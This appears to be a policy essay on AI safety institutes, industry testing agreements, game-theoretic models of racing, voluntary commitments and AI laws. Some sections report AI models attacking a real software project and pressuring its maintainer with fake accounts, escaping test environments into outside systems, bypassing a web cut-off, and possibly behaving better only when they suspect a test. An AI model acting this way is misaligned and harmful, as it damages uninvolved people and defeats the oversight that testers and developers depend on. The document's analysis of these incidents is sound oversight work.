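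Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff have recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. ABC News gives no example of an altered finding, but the evidence so far favours the critics. White House officials had already interrupted the centre's reports in June, and the main proposals to increase its budget came from Congress.

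On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law, so that a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it alone. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts it could hire.

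The unanimous vote suggests that the centre's problems do not come simply from one party opposing safety. Support for a popular agency can also become tied to other interests. Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader bipartisan draft bill, includes a section on the centre and would also override many state AI laws. Companies that dislike those laws therefore have a reason to support the centre, whatever they think of its tests.

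Authorising $20 million would not provide the money, because Congress decides spending separately. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate amount for the centre. That is about 40 per cent less than the $1.85 billion for 2026, although the two totals may not cover the same accounts. It is hard to hire specialists when temporary funding lasts only until 11 December and the levels for 2027 are unsettled, as the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes them.

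The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July that US federal research funding would fall in 2027. When lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in delayed National Science Foundation grants, he said he did not know the details. The administration has also proposed letting political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which projects to fund. Kovac reports that Kratsios defended this as a way to get bolder research.

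Expert reviewers can be too cautious, and ARIA's cancelled competition shows that one person with authority sometimes decides better than a committee. But ARIA's director was a specialist in the subject. An appointee without that knowledge would have every reason to favor projects that produce good news before the next election over foundational safety research, which seldom does.

### The British institute

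Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American centre's, before the Treasury promised it £120 million in October 2026. It has more than 100 technical staff, enough to test new models and do its own research.

AISI has also been through political changes. In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name to reflect a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In July 2026 the government abolished AISI's parent department, the science department, and moved the institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. AISI is now formally closer to the head of government than CAISI is, so closeness to political power cannot by itself explain the American centre's problems. Steady funding and the freedom to publish probably matter more.

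AISI's testing software, Inspect, is free for companies, governments and academics. AISI researchers found serious weaknesses in a model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before release. One of its studies found that extra training in political persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive but less accurate. Another found that nearly one in ten people in Britain used AI for emotional purposes every week. A company would have little to gain by publishing either result about its own products.

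AISI still depends on developers to act on what it finds. It can advise ministers about a model it considers too dangerous, but it cannot delay the model's release.

### A test that reached a real project

In July 2026, one of AISI's tests affected somebody outside the institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

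When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, it attacked no less often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. A developer therefore cannot find out how a model will behave just by asking it what is right. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may only behave better when they suspect a test.

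The software maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Medical researchers need a volunteer's consent and an ethics committee's approval, and a public body that tests dangerous AI needs similar rules. It could run the tests on an imitation of the internet, or have a person approve anything that leaves the laboratory. Either precaution can make the results less reliable, because a model may recognise an artificial setting and change its behaviour. For most tests the precautions are still worth taking, since a public institute has no right to expose strangers to a risk it is supposed to prevent.

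AISI published an account of its own failure, which governments do not always do. Anthropic's account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But AISI ran the test and Anthropic made the model, so both had an interest in how the incident was described. An account by an investigator with no part in the incident would have been more convincing.

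### Dependence on the companies

A public body that depends too much on the companies it studies can do its job badly even without pressure from ministers. Economists call it "capture" when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Capture can happen without bribery, because an agency may avoid conclusions that would lead the industry to stop cooperating.

AI testers need the developer's help to test a model before release. Once it is on sale, they can test it without asking, much as American safety officials can buy a new car and crash it into a wall without asking the manufacturer. In May 2026 the American centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, alongside renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In the June executive order, the White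 House asked for voluntary access up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days.

Under such agreements, a developer that dislikes a report can deliver the next model a week late or answer questions slowly, without withdrawing from the agreement. The testers know this when they decide how strongly to word their conclusions. They do have some bargaining power, because developers want government customers and would look bad if they refused to cooperate, but they have much less when a company is in a hurry.

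Even good access may not produce evidence the public can check. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

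Anthropic had a serious reason for withholding the details, since publishing them could speed up its competitors and make the race more dangerous. But the company under review decided what readers could see, and METR separately concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's conclusion is still far more useful than Anthropic's word alone, because an independent reviewer saw the evidence.

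A public institute that relies on companies' consent is in much the same position as METR. Its one advantage is that it can privately brief ministers on material too sensitive to publish. Such briefings can protect the public only if the institute's agreement with the company allows them and ministers act on what they hear.

Public bodies can also come to depend on companies for money. OpenAI helped fund AISI's Alignment Project while AISI was testing OpenAI's models, and the October package relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for credits. Company money pays for more research, and nobody has shown that it has changed a test result. The risk that it will is greatest when a company can decide each year whether to pay again. A government could reduce that risk by accepting only fixed multi-year payments, giving donors no say over projects, and separating the staff who manage the gifts from those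 who test the donors' models.

Public computing power would also make university researchers less dependent on donated credits, although they would still need permission to study unreleased models. In June the House science committee voted 29–0 to give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data that began as a pilot in 2024. Roll Call quotes Obernolte's concern that advanced research might otherwise take place only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

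Pay is harder to fix. Public institutes recruit people who could earn much more at the companies they test, and some of them will want to work there later, which gives them a reason not to annoy those companies. A ban on moving to those companies would remove that reason, but it would also put off recruits from industry, who know best where to look for problems. A short waiting period is a reasonable compromise, combined with salaries above the normal government scale for a few technical posts. The House bill's limit on technical experts would make such posts scarcer.

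These weaknesses matter most when a public body judges particular products, and much less when it funds a mathematician who needs no access to a company's models and hopes to publish everything. A government with a weak testing institute might still be able to fund good foundational research, as long as it lets people who understand the projects choose them.

### Free riding among governments

Even a competent, independent institute mostly benefits people outside the country that pays for it, so governments can free-ride on one another.

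Suppose the public in the five-company example lives in three countries of equal size, and all five companies are in one of them, the home country. Acting alone, the home country would pay for $100 million of research, half the best amount. At that point, another dollar of research is worth 50 cents to each of the other countries, so they would pay nothing.

| Arrangement | Home country pays | Each other country pays | Total research | Home country's net gain | Each other country's net gain |
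|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 | 0 | 100 | 361 | 230 |
| Costs shared in proportion to benefits | 100 | 50 | 200 | 430 | 215 |
| Home country pays extra | 150 | 25 | 200 | 380 | 240 |

(All amounts are in millions of dollars.)

Sharing the costs in proportion to the benefits leaves the other two countries worse off than if they had refused to pay. Each will agree only if its share is below about $35 million. The home country then has to pay almost two-thirds of the total for half of the benefit, but it still gains from the deal.

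The United States is home to most of the leading developers, yet Britain spends about eight times as much on its AI safety institute, or roughly forty times as much per person. These budgets leave out other public research, so they do not measure each country's whole contribution. The United States may be relying partly on British work, but American disputes over who should test models and who should see the results probably explain the gap better than deliberate free riding does.

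Britain also gets benefits that other countries cannot easily share. Its ministers have experts to consult when something goes wrong, and early access gives them some influence over companies based abroad. These benefits may explain why smaller countries such as Singapore have set up institutes too. But they give governments more reason to fund testing and advice than theory, because a theorem helps every country equally.

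How much other countries gain depends on what each government publishes. Any country can use Inspect without paying for its development. If the United States classifies its tests, its allies cannot free-ride on them and may have to repeat the work, just as companies repeat each other's work when they keep safety research secret. Joint tests by the two institutes, or by the wider international network, avoid some of this duplication. Governments could avoid more of it, at very little cost, if each promised to publish its testing methods except where publication would help an attacker.

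## When voluntary agreements hold and when they fail

A government that only provides funding and convenes meetings can't make a developer keep its commitments. A voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty of its own, so it lasts only as long as keeping it benefits the developer more than breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives fairly exact conditions for when this is the case. The record of earlier promises shows how companies have behaved in practice.

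### Careful or rushed

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each can be careful, which means finishing its safety tests and fixing any problems they reveal, or it can rush. The table shows what each outcome is worth to A and then to B, on an arbitrary scale, in two games.

| What the companies do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
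| A rushes, B is careful | 3, 1 | 4, 1 |
| A is careful, B rushes | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Both rush | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to chase a hare. Similarly, a company does better to be careful if its rival is careful, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and to rush if its rival rushes, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Suppose company A thinks company B will be careful with probability p. Being careful is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, to A, and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so being careful is better whenever p is above one half. A meeting that raises each company's confidence that the other will be careful from 40 to 60 per cent can therefore move both from rushing to being careful, which doubles their payoffs without a contract or a fine.

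Talk is less reliable than this suggests. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in such a game, even a company that plans to rush wants its rival to be careful, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. It would promise to be careful whatever it intended, so the rival learns nothing from the promise. When Gary Charness tested this on volunteers in 2000, a message sent before the choice still made the better outcome much more common. But a company can reassure a rival more by paying for something it would have no use for if it planned to rush, such as a long contract with an outside tester.

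Trust is also harder in a larger group. Suppose there are six companies and a single rushed release spoils the careful outcome for everyone, as with a weakest-link good. Each company then needs to believe there is a better than even chance that all five others will be careful before it will be careful itself. If it treats their choices as independent, it needs about 87 per cent confidence in each.

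In the prisoner's dilemma, a company scores one point more by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival rushes. So both companies rush and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful. They can meet, sincerely agree that being careful together would be better, and still rush afterwards. Trust does not help, because a company that was certain its rival would be careful would still gain by rushing.

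The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ in whether a company values getting ahead alone more than being safe together. The stag hunt is the better description if a model that escaped control would hurt its developer as badly as anyone else. The prisoner's dilemma is better if getting ahead would bring a lasting lead and the developer thinks a disaster is unlikely. Companies may also disagree about which game they are in. If company A sees a stag hunt and company B sees a prisoner's dilemma, B rushes, and A rushes too because it expects B to. Shared evidence about the risks could then do more good than another exchange of promises, because it might change how B values the outcomes.

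### What repetition can do

Developers release models again and again, so each can punish a rival for breaking an agreement. Suppose A and B start out careful in the prisoner's dilemma, on the understanding that if either rushes, both will rush from then on. A company that breaks the agreement gains one point now, 4 instead of 3. In every later round it loses one point, because it gets 2 instead of 3. If a point in the next round is worth d points today, the future losses add up to

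d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d)

The agreement holds if d, the weight a company gives the next round relative to the present one, is at least one half. A company's d is lower if it is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

The calculation assumes that the rival discovers the breach before the next round begins. If discovery takes longer, the cheat collects the extra point in each round until then. For the agreement to hold, the next round has to count for 71 per cent as much as this one if rivals find out after two rounds, and 84 per cent if they find out after four. If they never find out, the agreement fails even if the next round counts for just as much as this one. AI companies can cut a test short or understate a model's abilities without outsiders noticing, so detection is probably the hardest condition for them to meet. An outside auditor could help a great deal, but only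 if its findings reach the other companies or the public.

The punishment is also flawed. It keeps the companies careful by threatening that all of them will be careless, and the public would suffer most if they carried out the threat. One false accusation could trigger it. The companies could agree to a milder punishment, such as rushing for two rounds and then trying again, but it would deter less.

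The agreement is weaker still if the companies know when the race will end. If both knew that the tenth round was the last, neither would have a reason to be careful in it, since no punishment could follow. Being careful in the ninth round would then earn no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In experiments, people usually cooperate until close to the end, but the final rounds matter most if the most dangerous models come last.

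The prospect of the race ending can undermine the agreement even if the companies don't know when it will end. Suppose they value next year's profits at 90 per cent of this year's, which is easily enough to sustain the agreement. If they also see an even chance that somebody will win for good this year, next year counts for only 45 per cent, and the agreement fails. The chance of a permanent win also raises the payoff from rushing. If rushing alone were worth 8 instead of 4, the next round would have to count for 83 per cent as much as this one for the agreement to hold.

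Nobody knows whether the AI race has a finish line. The best argument that it does is that AI increasingly helps to build its successors, so the first company to automate its research could get too far ahead for anyone to punish it for breaking an agreement. If being second is often the better position, as Askell and colleagues thought possible, the temptation to break the agreement mostly disappears. Whether an agreement holds depends on what the companies believe, and a company that expects the race to end soon will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

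### Two models of the race

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists competitive pressure among the "risk amplifiers" that make every other danger from AI worse. Economists and philosophers have built formal models to find out how much worse competition makes these dangers and what would help.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an influential paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its system causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e, the level of "enmity", is 0, a team doesn't mind who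 wins, and when it is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can narrowly overtake it with safety s − L. The follower's chance of a safe win, and so its payoff, is then also s − L. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower does better by overtaking only when s is greater than L/e, so the leader chooses s = L/e, or complete safety if L/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60 per cent, and increasing the lead to 0.5 as well removes it.

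Surprisingly, more information can increase the risk in the model. If two teams with a maximum capability of 1 and enmity of 1 know neither team's capability, even their own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. If they know both capabilities, the average risk is 67 per cent, because teams that are nearly equal in capability give up almost all their safety. Adding a third team raises these figures to 67 and 75 per cent.

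That is awkward for a government that wants rivals to share what they know. But Emery-Xu and others later found that making capabilities public usually reduces risk, according to a summary by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager. The exceptions were races with intense rivalry in which cutting corners almost guaranteed victory. The repeated game also depends on knowing whether a company has kept its promises, which the company can show without revealing how capable its next model is. A government forum could reasonably encourage companies to share information about failures and test methods while discouraging them from comparing progress, which is also safer under competition law.

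Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what a government or a cloud company could achieve by changing the price of computing power. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so a developer with twice its only rival's performance wins two times out of three. Safety follows the formula

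s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

Here X is the computing power spent on safety, p is the system's performance, and s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster. Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90 per cent chance. If each of two developers has those odds and either could cause a disaster, the chance that neither does is 81 per cent. If a disaster happens, every developer loses something and the winner gets no prize. A and α measure how well spending on safety works. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its capability grows. θ can be negative if the market rewards only safe systems, as it may with self-driving cars.

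For identical developers, cheaper computing power reduces safety if θ is high enough. If safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, this happens when θ is above 1. When θ is 2, a developer that doubles the computing power it uses for both sees its odds of safety fall by 29 per cent, because the gain in performance lowers the odds more than the gain in safety raises them. When θ is 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds by 19 per cent.

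In the model, as a subsidy lowers one developer's price for computing power towards zero while its rivals pay the full price, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises towards 100 per cent. The rivals can hardly compete, so the subsidised developer no longer has to put everything into performance and can be as safe as it likes. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, too, a developer with a big enough lead can be completely safe.

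But a modest subsidy can do harm. It may make the favoured developer more capable without making it secure, and lead the others to cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues compared half-price computing for a more productive developer, for its weaker rival and for both, and found that with a very high θ the best choice was to subsidise nobody. The developer that worries most about safety is not always the best one to subsidise either. If it merely expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidising its less worried rival is often better. The subsidy eases the pressure on the rival to rush, while the worried developer would not have sacrificed much safety anyway.

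These patterns come from solving the game by computer for many combinations of numbers, and they depend on strong assumptions. The prize is fixed, so a developer with no serious rivals gains nothing from a better system. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result about large subsidies would not strictly hold if developers also valued performance for its own sake. Real companies can sell a better model even when nobody is close behind. The model also assumes that developers cannot drop out and that the government knows each developer's characteristics exactly. In reality, the losers could turn to investors or to another government, which might respond with its own subsidy. The subsidy would also have to be enormous, and it would create a company dominant enough to ignore the government that funded it.

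A more basic limitation is that both models describe a single race with one winner, in which companies cannot make agreements. They also leave out spillovers, the starting point of the case for public research. Jensen and colleagues examined the effect of developers disagreeing about A, the productivity of safety spending, but not the effect of published research raising A for all of them. The models are useful mainly as a warning that helping "responsible" developers a little can backfire, and they are weak evidence that a government could safely pick a winner.

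### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company against detailed criteria, using only public information. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The average was a little over half. The companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

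A low score may mean that a company broke its promise or that it didn't disclose what it did. Companies can reasonably keep security measures secret, since a detailed description could help a thief, but secrecy is much harder to justify for other commitments. The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, and each scored at least 60 per cent. They may have taken their promises more seriously, or they may already have been doing most of what they promised. Without a comparison of the same companies before and after they signed, the scores are weak evidence of what the commitments changed.

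The study is more conclusive about how the commitments were designed. The White House created no way to monitor them or report progress to the public, and much of the wording was too vague to establish what would count as keeping them. More than two years later, outsiders still could not tell what many of the companies had done. In the repeated game, such an agreement fails because companies can't tell when a rival has broken it, so they can't punish the breach.

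The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies, and later four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each company was to state in its framework which risks it would consider intolerable, and promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. In 2025 the evaluator METR counted 12 of the 20 companies with published policies. xAI had produced only a draft by the deadline.

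A clear deadline evidently helped, because anyone could check whether a document existed. It was much harder to judge whether companies followed their documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. No independent body could settle the dispute, and Google faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

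Neither of these counts measures whether anybody is safer. The chemical industry provides better evidence, because American plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since the late 1980s. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the whole industry lost public trust. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety practices that every member had to adopt. In its first decade, the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties.

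In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that some companies used the programme to deflect attention from their pollution, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

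The companies had not joined at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger again found that taking part did not reduce pollution, and even seemed to raise it, but they found fewer accidents at members' plants. One plausible explanation is that companies have more reason to prevent explosions, which destroy their own plants and make the news, than pollution, which slowly harms the neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, they will keep promises that save them from embarrassing failures and neglect those that mainly protect other people. The trade association eventually decided that promises were not enough, and in the 2000s it began to require certification by outside auditors.

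### The White House Accord

The largest current test of voluntary promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. It followed incidents in which AI models got into other organisations' computer systems. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models reaching the internet from test environments and entering outside systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

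Six people signed for their companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI (part of SpaceX), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon had joined the 2023 commitments but did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

The text takes up one page. It says that companies training and releasing frontier models should have four layers of protection:

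- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent the model from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

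The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". But Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism or system for monitoring compliance at the signing. The agreement also contained no dates. These were also the main faults of the 2023 commitments.

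On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force had formally adopted a charter by mid-October, as *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported. It told companies to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed the first deadlines, which Stan lists from the White House's statement.

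| Deadline | Commitment | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only that the team exists |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Only if the company publishes them |
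| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises | Only if the company reports on the meeting |

Dates matter, as the Seoul commitments showed. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But no date has been set for finishing an audit, and the auditors will start up to a month before the minimum standards are due. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, also points out that the White House has not defined the "critical areas" that the controls should cover. The promise about the board is especially weak, since the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

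#### The case for the accord

Defenders see the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters it was not the only thing the companies would ever do, and Amodei, who had called for much more, also described it as "a start", according to Basu. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

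Speed is a good argument for voluntary agreements. The companies went from signing to specific deadlines in about nine weeks, while Congress was at an impasse and the president opposed new legislation. Trump also argued that models are so complex that they are very hard for outsiders to get into. That is a reason to use the companies' own knowledge, but an equally good reason to want independent auditors with plenty of access.

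Regular meetings could also encourage cooperation, since each company would expect to deal with the others again. A president can also punish a company in ways that no agreement mentions. Earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use, so the six companies know that the White House can hurt them. Such pressure may help enforce the accord, but it depends on what the president wants at the time, and a company could face it for reasons unrelated to safety.

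#### The case against it

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December deadlines did not remove this problem, because each company can write its own minimum standards, choose its own auditor and have its own directors judge the result. Independent directors may have little power at a company such as Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

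The accord may also change very little. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that existing controls do not always work. The OpenAI model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face first bypassed a mechanism meant to cut it off from the web. Companies can easily keep a promise to do what they already do, so good compliance in January would not prove that the accord works.

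On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had disregarded staff warnings about security months before that breach. If so, people at OpenAI could see the problem, but no one had both the power and the will to stop the work. A board committee that hears directly from auditors, the most promising part of the accord, could help with that. But none of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model until it has fixed a serious fault. That is what being careful means in the two games, and it is the point at which a company in a close race would most want to rush.

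Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, goes further, arguing in a quote reported by Duball that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the dynamics of the race can reduce the risks. The evidence from chemicals and from the 2023 commitments supports him when promises are costly to keep and nobody checks them. Voluntary agreements may still have some value, since companies published safety frameworks that they might otherwise never have written.

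The companies could answer much of the criticism without waiting for a law by naming their auditors, publishing their minimum standards and letting the auditors release a summary of their findings. According to Faisal, the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which could at least circulate the results among rivals. But two of the six signatories, Nvidia and xAI, were not members of the Forum in 2025. Unless they have joined since, they may hear about a breach late or not at all.

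## What binding rules add

A law, unlike a grant or a meeting, can require companies to use known safety methods, have someone check that they do, and penalize those that don't.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a company gains one point by rushing, whatever its rival does. Suppose a regulator takes F points from any company that rushes. Against a careful rival, rushing then earns 4 − F points, compared with 3 for being careful. Against a rival that rushes, it earns 2 − F, compared with 1. If F is above 1, being careful is better in both cases. With a penalty of 1.5, both companies are careful, each gets 3 points, and neither is penalized. The same penalty works in the stag hunt, where it also removes the need for trust, because a company does better by being careful even if it expects its rival to rush.

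Regulators don't catch every company that rushes. If the chance of being penalized is q, the average penalty for rushing is qF, so F has to be above 1/q. The penalty must be larger if rushing alone could win a lasting lead. In the previous section's example, such a lead made rushing alone worth 8 instead of 4, five points more than being careful.

| Chance of paying the penalty | Penalty needed if rushing gains 1 | Penalty needed if rushing gains 5 |
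|---|---|---|
| 100% | Above 1 | Above 5 |
| 50% | Above 2 | Above 10 |
| 20% | Above 5 | Above 25 |
| 5% | Above 20 | Above 100 |

A regulator can't keep raising fines to make up for weak detection, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If the most a company can pay is 10 points, the regulator has to catch more than one in ten offenders to deter rushing when it gains a company 1 point, and more than half when it gains 5. This assumes that companies judge their chances correctly, and an overconfident one may rush anyway.

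California's frontier-AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025). Lawmakers lowered the cap from $10 million before passing the bill, a California Assembly committee analysis shows. The smallest company the law counts as "large" has revenue of just over $500 million a year, and earns $1 million in about 18 hours. If it had a one-in-ten chance of paying the fine, a violation would cost it $100,000 on average, surely less than a month's lead is worth to a frontier developer. The fine is too small to change what a company does in a close race, but the law may still influence companies because they also fear bad publicity and multiple violations.

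### Matching the rule to the gap

| Instrument | Problem it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to use a safety method | Companies ignore a method that works | Somebody has to know which methods work |
| Disclosure | Outsiders cannot see what a company does | The company writes its own account |
| Outside audit | The company's account may be wrong | The auditor may want to be hired again |
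| Liability | Damage falls on strangers | The company may be unable to pay |
| Compulsory insurance | The company may be unable to pay | Insurers may misjudge rare disasters |

Disclosure laws, audits and insurance work better together. An auditor needs a written standard to judge a company's conduct against, and a disclosure law can supply one. An insurer can then use the audit to set its premiums.

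Liability can also create a duty to use safety research without a new statute. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, once somebody publishes a cheap and reliable test for deception in AI models, a developer that skips it takes a greater legal risk. Public research can then influence even companies that didn't ask for it, provided that victims can prove what caused their losses.

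### What the European and American laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares laws up to June 2026, notes that the Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

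California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the main duties | Above 10²⁵ training operations, or chosen by the AI Office | Above 10²⁶, from developers with revenue over $500m | The same as California |
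| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Outside evaluation | Expected by the Code, with exceptions | Optional, but companies must disclose how far they used it | The same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
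| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |

Europe's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion, so even a small chance of that fine would matter to it.

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) also requires a report on each new model, including a summary of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law bans materially false statements about these risks and protects employees who report dangers. It turns a voluntary safety framework into a legal duty, but companies write their own frameworks, so they can comply most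 easily by promising little. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which in a close race could be after the model's release.

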